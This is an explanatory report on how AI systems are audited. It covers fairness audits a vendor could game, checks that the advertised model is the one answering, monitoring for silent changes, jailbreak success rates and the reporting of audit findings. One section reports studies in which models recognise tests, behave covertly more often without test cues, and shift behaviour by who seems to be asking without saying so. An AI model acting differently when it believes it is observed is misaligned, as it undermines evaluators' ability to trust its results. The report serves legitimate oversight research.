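The company has to keep these answers the same because the auditor could ask the same questions again. Let μ be the property the auditor cares about, such as the difference between men's and women's selection rates. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if the auditor's estimate of μ is within ε of its true value for every such *h′*.

An ordinary random sample can describe *h* accurately and still fall far short of this standard. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the tool selects 300 of each, and the auditor asks about 200 applicants. The vendor can leave those 200 decisions unchanged, then select all the other men and reject all the other women. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) proved in *Fairness Auditing* that when the groups are the same size, the gap can grow by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*. Here *N* is the number of decisions worth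 changing (700 rejected men and 300 selected women), *B* is the number of questions and *s* is the size of each group. With 200 questions, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, even if the auditor asks about the most useful 200 people. Keeping it to 5 points would require asking about 950 people, nearly half the applicants.

Employers would notice a tool that rejected almost every woman, so no sensible vendor would go this far. The bound assumes a company that can build any model and doesn't care whether it works. In the same paper's experiments with ordinary models, the company could do less damage than the bound allows, and larger audits reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

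An auditor can do better by knowing what type of model the company uses. If the tool adds up points for experience and education, each answer also limits how it can score other applicants, and Yan and Zhang describe a way of choosing questions that uses this. But Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats random sampling, because the auditor can't learn anything about one answer from another. Their work covers models that make yes-or-no decisions, but a language model whose instructions the vendor can rewrite is probably at least as flexible.

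Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a company that recognises every audit question and answers it with a fairer model than the one its users get. The auditor can guard against this by already knowing some of the right answers. For the CV tool, experienced recruiters might score 500 CVs. If the tool's scores differed from theirs too often, that would suggest the vendor had doctored its answers. However, a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep the recruiters' scores secret.

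Secrecy helps only up to a point. In experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 questions, the gap it could hide shrank to zero on one easy task, judging whether the person in a photograph was smiling. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness. Hiring is more like the harder tasks, because good recruiters often disagree about a candidate, and the auditor has to tolerate similar disagreement from the tool.

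These results assume the worst case, in which the company can identify every question. An auditor can make that harder by testing without notice, from ordinary accounts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like normal traffic, so that a provider can't spot them and send them to a better model. The auditor should also choose which records to examine. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an auditee who picks the sample can make it look representative and fair even when the full data are unfair. For the CV tool, the most convincing check is probably to get real scores from employers, submit the same CVs again and see whether the scores match.

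### Proving which model answered

The vendor's auditor also needs to know whether the developer supplies the model it advertises. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a smaller model or to a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. Asking the model its name doesn't help much, because Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a hidden instruction could often make one model give another's name. The classifiers they trained to tell the text of quantised copies from that of the originals did no better than guessing.

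*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The auditor sends 200 requests, then uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers together, so the test corrects for any shift across the batch, then counts the answers that still look out of place. When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers no more than 6.9% of the time. The previous version of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, was harder to catch at the same rate of substitution. The test caught it 42% of the time when the auditor fixed the settings and kept the answers short, but almost never with default settings and longer answers.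 The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which the developer of a closed model won't publish. And because the test treats a provider's default instructions as an honest setting, it isn't suited to finding a harmful instruction.

A model's output can also carry a natural signature. Before choosing each word, a language model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) showed that these scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which is different for each model. The ellipse arises because the last steps of the calculation put the model's internal values on a sphere, then stretch and rotate it. A developer could give the ellipse to a trusted auditor, who could check whether outputs came from the model without seeing its full weights or the user's prompt. Forging a large model's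 signature would take impractically long with known methods, though nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

A later signature needs only the model's ranking of words from most to least likely. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, proved that it is computationally hard to give another model a last layer that allows the same rankings. In their tests, a single small training update changed the signature completely. But both signatures depend only on the last layer, so a company could retrain the earlier layers without changing either signature. Many providers also don't give customers the probabilities or rankings that these checks require.

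Cryptographic proofs give the strongest evidence. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights, and can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that the committed weights produced that answer from the given input, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a proving time of about 13 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) by a model with 13 billion weights. The leading models are almost certainly much larger. The vendor Attestable reports a far faster system, at 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights, but differences in hardware and security make the comparison unreliable.

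An auditor does not need a proof for every answer, and *NanoZK* (2026) proposes proving a sample. As with the release records, a random sample of 59 CV scores would give a 95% chance of catching a wrong model that produced 5% of them. At 13 minutes each, 59 proofs would take about 13 hours on one processor. The auditor should pick the scores from employers' records after the employers have received them, so that the developer can't prepare.

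Commitments can also protect a test from a developer that tunes its model to the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves what the committed model scored. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens. The proof certifies one version of the model, but not that customers get that version. The auditor would also need proofs that the answers customers receive come from the committed weights.

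A proof covers only the calculation it describes. If it describes the model but not the filter in front of the model, the developer can switch the filter off and every proof will still be valid. Secure hardware can attest to which program a chip is running. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof but requires trust in the chip's maker. For now, an auditor can make it harder and more expensive for a company to substitute another system, but can't rule it out. Brundage and colleagues claim to rule out substitution only at their highest level of assurance, which they don't yet consider feasible.

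### When the system changes after the audit

An honest company can also invalidate an audit finding by changing its system, sometimes without realising it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of Anthropic's models in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other.

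Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which customers reach a model, and recorded the probabilities for the first word of the reply. A year of this would cost about 14 cents per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. If changes arrive at random at these rates, an endpoint has about an 11% chance of staying the same for a year at Fireworks and about a 45% chance at Chutes. The method doesn't identify the cause of a change, so some of the changes may have been harmless, such as new server software.

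Only some endpoints return probabilities. For the others, the 2026 paper uses prompts for which two possible next words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the model alters which word appears in the text.

Monitoring the developer's model does not reveal what the vendor has changed around it. Changes to several parts of the CV tool could invalidate an audit finding.

| What changes | Example | What the auditor should repeat |
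|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The vendor tells the model to favour local experience | Paired CVs and selection rates |
| Filters | A new setting lets applicants' ages through to the model | Checks on what the model receives, and paired CVs that differ in age |
| Tools | The tool starts to search for applicants online | Paired CVs, and tests for private details in the results |
| Routing | The developer sends requests to a cheaper model at busy times | Accuracy tests at different times of day |
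| Model | The developer replaces the model but keeps its name | All the technical tests |
| Users | Hospitals begin to use a tool tested on office jobs | Selection rates for the new jobs |

An auditor can make these limits part of the finding by adding an expiry condition. For example, the auditor might write that the result on selection rates applies to version 4 of the instructions and the developer's March model, and that it lapses when either changes, when the ratio for any quarter falls below 0.80, or after 12 months. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the type of review to how fast the thing being reviewed changes. Governance and safety culture would get a deep review at intervals, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra one, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour.

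The triggers are difficult to set. If every change voided the whole audit, the vendor would rarely have a valid one and might delay security fixes to keep it. If only "major" changes counted, the vendor would have an incentive to call its changes minor. It would be better for the auditor to list the triggers in advance and require a short test after smaller changes, such as resubmitting the 50 pairs of CVs with and without parental leave. Some of the pairs should stay secret, because the vendor could otherwise tune the system to pass only that test.

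### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can mislead an auditor even when the company is honest and nothing has changed since the audit. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", in a test of whether it would flatter a user's political views. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models of the time were good at telling tests from real conversations.

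Some evidence suggests that this recognition affects behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, described experiments on the reasoning that models write before they act. Models behaved covertly more often when researchers removed passages about being tested, and less often when researchers inserted such passages into other reasoning. A good result from a model that recognises the test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a bad result is still worrying.

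Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported a study for the non-profit lab Transluce in which they gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. The identities included well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and members of the public. The researchers indicated who the user was through details such as an email address and a short note about their job.

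With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma, and it graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic. It was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from her, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

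The effects are small, and the study mostly measured what models wrote about themselves or others, not how they carried out important work. But an auditor who logs in with a recognisable name and a work email address may see different behaviour than an ordinary customer would. The auditor can't apply a single correction, because the direction of the effect varies with the person and the task. A sensible precaution is to run the same tests under several identities, including ordinary ones, and compare the results.

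Auditors cannot reliably detect the problem by reading a model's reasoning. In the main experiments, Claude mentioned that it might be in a test in only 1.5% of 14,066 trials and mentioned the user's identity in 0.84%, although its behaviour had shifted. In the comparison across models, the older GLM-4.6 mentioned a possible test in 31% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 7.7%. The newest GPT and Claude models in the study did so in less than 3%, but the shifts in behaviour persisted.

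The rate also depends heavily on the clues in the test. When the researchers described the user as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude mentioned that it might be in a test in as many as 48% of responses for some identities. A low rate on one set of tasks therefore doesn't show that a model seldom recognises tests. The model may even have recognised those tasks as tests, since it can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

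### Whether to sample real use

Auditors could address this by examining what the model does for real users. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing a random sample of interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

Like driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads, Chiodo's approach gathers evidence from real use. It suits common failures in a product already in use, such as the CV tool's treatment of parental leave. Steinhardt's objection is stronger for rare and severe failures. A sample of 1,000 conversations will probably contain no attempt to build a weapon, and nobody can sample the real use of a model before its release. Real conversations also contain private information, so the auditor may see only an edited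 version.

Sampling can still help an auditor decide how far to trust the tests. Suppose a model that writes software skips a required security check in none of 1,000 test tasks but in 12 of 1,000 real ones. If the true rates were the same, the chance of all 12 failures falling among the real tasks would be only about 1 in 4,000. The model may have recognised the tests, or the real tasks may have been harder. To find out which, the auditor could copy some of the real tasks, with their files and earlier messages, and run them again as tests. If the model skips the check about as often as it did in real use, the original tests were probably too easy. If it still never skips the check, the auditor should suspect that it can distinguish tests from real use, and give the clean test results much less weight.

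## Reporting results so that audits can be compared

Two auditors can test the same model honestly, publish different results and both be right. Suppose a developer promises that its filters block 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but a jailbreak gets past them 2% of the time. An auditor who makes one attempt per request reports a success rate of about 2%. Another auditor makes ten attempts and counts a request as a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, that auditor reports:

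1 − 0.98^10 = 0.183, or about 18%

The lower figure describes someone who tries once and gives up, and the higher one describes a persistent attacker. A reader can't reliably convert one into the other, because attempts on the same request often succeed or fail together. If the jailbreak always works on 2% of the requests and never on the rest, ten attempts per request still succeed on only 2% of them. The auditor should therefore measure and report both figures.

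A report also has to state several other choices:

- the version of the model and its filters;
- the prompts, including any worked examples;
- the tools the model could use, such as a program for running code;
- the budget, meaning how much text the model could produce and how long the testers worked;
- the grader, which could be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, and the grader's instructions;
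- the exclusions, meaning any results the auditor left out.

Exclusions are easy to overlook. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 of 200 tasks, and 20 others crash because of a fault in the testing software. The score is 45% if the auditor counts the crashes as failures and 50% if the auditor excludes them.

### When several institutes ran the same tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), whose members are government institutes from ten jurisdictions, has run joint tests to find out how much such choices matter. In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, differed by more than five percentage points, with Singapore lowest at 89.9%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different rules for extracting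 the final answer. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and all three results were within 1.6 points of one another.

The teams also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The model scored 73.3 in the British team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American team's. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. If the audit had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American team's test and failed the other two.

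A second exercise, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes, covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third was about agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the results. One half of it tested two unnamed open models on 119 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. The teams then changed one setting at a time:

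- **Attempts:** on the easier set of 79 exercises, one model solved 57% of them in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so for 49%. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Budget:** on the easier set, success rose steeply up to about 150,000 tokens. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even for a model that regularly used up its allowance.
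- **Temperature:** more randomness lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.
- **Prompts and tools:** changing the instructions had no significant effect. Nor did removing one tool, but the tools overlapped, so the agent could often do the same work with another.

The choice of exercises had a larger effect than any of these settings. It is a little surprising that the instructions made no difference, since they seem to have mattered a lot for SQuAD 2.0. An auditor probably can't tell in advance which settings are harmless for a particular model and test, so there is good reason to report them all.

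The other half of the exercise tested whether agents would leak private information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. AI graders disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed them for doing part of the task, while some AI graders passed them because they had not finished it.

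People also disagreed about the same transcript. Some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge, and they differed over questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. On some tasks, an agent failed if it could not use its tools, so a low safety score could mean that the agent was dangerous, incompetent or both.

The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator grades them. To keep grades comparable, the evaluator should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another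 back. An evaluator who adjusts the set-up during the evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

This is sensible advice, but the guidance leaves out agents and tests of safeguards, so it does not cover the jailbreak example. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the network will next work on best practices, particularly for agents. In the meantime, auditors could run each test twice, once with an agreed baseline set-up and once with the best set-up they can devise. Readers could use the baseline results to compare models and the other results to judge how dangerous a model could be.

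### Limited and reasonable assurance

Even with a complete description of the tests, most readers cannot tell how much confidence the conclusion deserves. Accountants deal with this by stating one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to make a seriously wrong conclusion unlikely, and gives a positive opinion, for example that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Audits of companies' annual accounts work this way. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem odd, and reports only having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. Companies often buy this cheaper review for their half-year accounts.

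The same distinction would apply to the rule that no model is released without a signed risk review. An auditor who read the procedure and interviewed three managers could give limited assurance, and would write that they had found no sign that the developer had broken the rule. An auditor who also tested a large random sample of releases from the system logs might be able to write that the developer had followed the rule in all material respects. Both conclusions are favourable, and a hurried reader could confuse them.

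An assurance level measures how confident an auditor is in a verdict, and an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The verdict therefore needs its own scale, such as the "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative" opinions in the EU's rules for large online platforms.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The table gives their January 2026 estimates of readiness, which assume new investment for the three higher levels.

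| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of the main systems; samples of logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing power; staff in several departments | Repeats of the company's own tests, extensive red-teaming, checks that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
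| AAL-3, high | Several years | All internals of all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, research on model internals, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities | Hardware verification, unannounced inspections, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

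At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks of testing the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, and can detect sloppiness or a favourable selection of test results, but probably not a determined fraud. At AAL-3, the auditor should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to convince people who assume that the company is trying to cheat. Accounting has no such level, so Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control. They suggest that it might one day help verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

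They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they describe these figures as very uncertain.

Readers can use the levels to see what an audit could have missed, but two auditors could easily assign different levels to the same audit. Suppose a team spends six weeks at a developer, sees some of a model's internals, repeats a sample of the company's tests and interviews people in four departments, but does not check that the audited model is the one customers use. The team's access fits AAL-2, but the audit's duration and the missing check fit AAL-1. The table's time ranges also overlap, since "a few months" could belong to either level. Some of the wording leaves room for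 judgement too. For example, an auditor at AAL-2 should verify "most or all" aspects of the company's argument that its model is safe.

METR's work inside Anthropic would be just as hard to classify. METR's continuing, employee-like access seems to go beyond AAL-2, but AAL-3 requires the authority to examine any system or decision, and Anthropic can end the access at any time. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the auditee to pay the auditor, so an audit that met every technical requirement would still not qualify if the auditee paid for it.

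Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want a future oversight body to define them more rigorously. That body could set a minimum for each level in every column of the table, and for independence. An audit would then get the lowest level it reaches on any of them, which would make the six-week audit AAL-1. This would stop a company from advertising the strongest part of a weak audit, though it might seem harsh on a team with good access. The report could still list the level for each part.

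Nobody seems to have published an audit with an AAL label since the proposal appeared. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits at AVERI, a new organisation that promotes frontier auditing. Developers' commitments to host evaluators may produce more reports to classify. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Without firmer AAL definitions, readers will struggle to tell whether two reports differ because of the companies or because one assessment went deeper.

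### What a report should contain

Existing reports tend to omit the facts a sceptical reader would want most. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine subjects. The reports did fairly well at explaining what the evaluators tested, averaging 1.25, and how they tested it, averaging 1.15. They averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid the evaluators.

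All seven reports by outside evaluators got zero for integrity. The low integrity scores therefore can't be explained by the fact that some of the 20 reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, for which the choice of an outside auditor may not have come up. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so an evaluator who explained that nobody had reviewed the report could still get full marks for reporting on review.

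Staufer and colleagues propose a standard summary called an audit card. It has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Under each heading, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or part of a longer report.

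A report on the developer's filters might cover these items and a few more:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The March model and its filters, in English; other languages and internal use not covered |
| Criteria | The filters block at least 99% of single attempts in an agreed set of requests |
| Access | Granted: queries, filter settings and two interviews. Refused: logs of real use, so the auditor can't say how often real attacks succeed |
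| Methods | 200 requests, ten attempts each, with no tools; two people graded every answer |
| Findings | 40 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.3% to 2.7%), so the filters fail. At least one attempt succeeded for 31 of the 200 requests, or 15.5% (11% to 21%) |
| Assurance | AAL-1 |
| Dissent | One auditor thought the requests easier than those of real attackers; the developer thought them harder |
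| Payment and conflicts | The developer chose the auditor and paid a fixed fee; one team member worked there until last year |
| Redactions | The developer removed two passages on how the filters work; the findings do not depend on them |
| Expiry | When the model or filters change, or after six months |

The second finding is lower than the 18% that independent attempts would give, because some requests succeeded several times and others never did. The interval for single attempts allows for this by treating the ten attempts at each request as related.

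Audit reports should record dissent separately because a consensus statement can hide a serious disagreement. If three auditors think a risk is low and the fourth thinks it is high, a report that calls it "moderate" gives a rating that none of them chose. Brundage and colleagues also propose documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the record, so that readers can see how the auditors responded.

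*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but advises leaving some material out of the public version. This includes jailbreak instructions, dangerous technical material and some of the test questions, because models might learn the answers in training if the questions were published. The paper distinguishes between three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need every detail to fix a fault. An auditor who keeps questions secret can still explain how the team wrote and checked them, and perhaps include a few invented examples.

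Many people will read only a summary of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish one with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Such a rule would have been useful for HireVue's press release about ORCAA's audit. Having the auditor write the summary would be better still, because an auditor may be reluctant to object to a client's slightly flattering version.

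### Standard formats and unexpected findings

If every report used the same headings in the same order, a reader could quickly see that one auditor had access to logs and another did not. Missing information would also be easier to notice. But a detailed form can narrow the audit. ORCAA learned about the uneven rate of human review at HireVue by asking an open question, and an auditor with two weeks to fill in 60 boxes may not ask such questions.

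According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the institutes in the international network agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process in which auditors can still choose their methods and change the scope if something unexpected comes up.

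The conflict is smaller if the format applies only to the report, not the investigation. One part of the report would give the result of every planned test, including unremarkable results. A separate part would describe anything else the auditor decided to pursue during the audit.

Suppose the planned tests of the filters are all in English, but a tester tries 20 requests in Hindi and 6 get through. The auditor should follow this up even though it was not in the plan. The auditor should also state in the report that the pattern was noticed first and then investigated, since it could be a chance result. A fresh set of Hindi requests would show whether the weakness is real, and the next auditor could add them to the standard tests. The contract needs to reserve some time for unplanned tests, since a company that pays for a fixed list has little reason to pay for extra ones later.

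### Measuring agreement between auditors

Reports in the same format could still reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat some audits. The second auditor should not see the first auditor's findings. The agent exercise's organisers took a similar precaution on a smaller scale after feedback from the previous round, when they kept the AI graders' verdicts out of the sheet that the human graders used.

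An oversight body could pick audits at random and run the comparison in two stages. It would first give the second team the evidence from the original audit, such as test transcripts and interview notes, without the conclusions. Any disagreement at this stage would come from how the teams interpret the evidence. The second team would then gather its own evidence from a preserved copy of the system. If the teams agreed in the first stage but not the second, the likely causes would be differences in their tests, what the company showed them, or what staff told them. The teams could then compare code and logs, as the institutes did for GSM8K.

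The percentage of matching verdicts can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two teams each judge 100 criteria. Both pass the company on 80 and both fail it on 5. On the remaining 15 they disagree, with one team passing 8 that the other fails, and failing 7 that the other passes. They agree on 85%, which sounds respectable. But one team passes 88 criteria and the other passes 87, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. The expected agreement by chance is:

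0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.78

A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how far the teams exceed this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

(0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.3

This is a poor result, because the teams agreed on only 5 of the 20 criteria where at least one of them found a failure. The oversight body should look at the other 15 to see whether the criteria were vague or one team was careless.

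Repeating an entire AAL-2 audit could cost another $1 million, so most checks would have to be smaller. A second team could regrade 200 transcripts in a few days. The oversight body could also give several auditors the same description of a completed audit and ask each to assign an assurance level. This would be a cheap test of whether the definitions are precise enough, and it wouldn't require access to a developer's systems.

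Two teams can also agree because they both miss the same problems, especially if they trained at the same places or use the same testing software. To measure accuracy as well as agreement, the oversight body needs some cases where it already knows the answer. It could plant faults in a practice model, as researchers do in auditing games, or add a few unreviewed releases to a practice set of company records. If both teams missed the same planted fault, their agreement about similar faults in a real company would be very weak evidence that they were right.

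## What required audits have produced in New York City and the European Union

Public reports make it easier for an oversight body to compare auditors' work, and both New York City and the European Union have required companies to publish them. New York City's requirement has applied to hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's applies to the largest online platforms, most of which published their first reports in late 2024. In both places, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

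### What New York requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. They must commission a yearly "bias audit" from an independent auditor, publish a summary on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tool. The law places no duties on the companies that build the tools, mainly because most of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

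The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, such as the CV tool, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied. Illinois is stricter, because its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

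The rules leave much to the auditor's discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. In the CV case, the tool's scores might slightly favour men, and employers might then widen or close the gap when choosing whom to interview. An audit of either stage would apparently satisfy the law.

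The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other evidence. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer that treats a CV score as one of several equal factors, but it would if the employer gave the score slightly more weight than the others. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

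### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report.

Wright and colleagues don't claim that the roughly 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer without one might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Another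 said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the study began. Employers have a strong motive to keep low ratios private, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. The city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A lawyer might well advise a large company that the fines are a smaller risk than a lawsuit.

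The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. They also searched within five months of the law taking effect, when some employers may still have been arranging their audits.

### What the auditors found difficult

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Many of them liked its purpose but thought it ineffective. Those who knew how the city had drafted it said software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. The public comments on the draft rules support this account, since industry groups wanted to keep the words "substantially assist" and civil society groups wanted to remove them.

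Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The rules gave so little guidance on how to sample the data that the same auditor said "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of the published report could not check.

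Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and thought this meant their tools could not be biased. Auditors reported that people guessed applicants' ethnicity or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly evenly split.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor's role is. Some believed an auditor should only measure and report, while others also advised clients on how to improve the result. Groves and colleagues also heard of employers that had used one of their own departments as the independent auditor. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Auditors also have a commercial interest in a law with a wider scope, and some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules.

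### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the reports themselves. New York City keeps no public collection of them, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours finding them. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.80, which seems to contradict the nine in 386 that Wright and colleagues found. But the two studies count different things. An audit can report up to 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and their 14 combinations. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the ratios are independent, the chance that an audit with 23 of them has at least one low ratio is:

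1 − 0.977^23 = 0.41

The results are therefore closer than they look, and the later study also covered a longer period and more audits.

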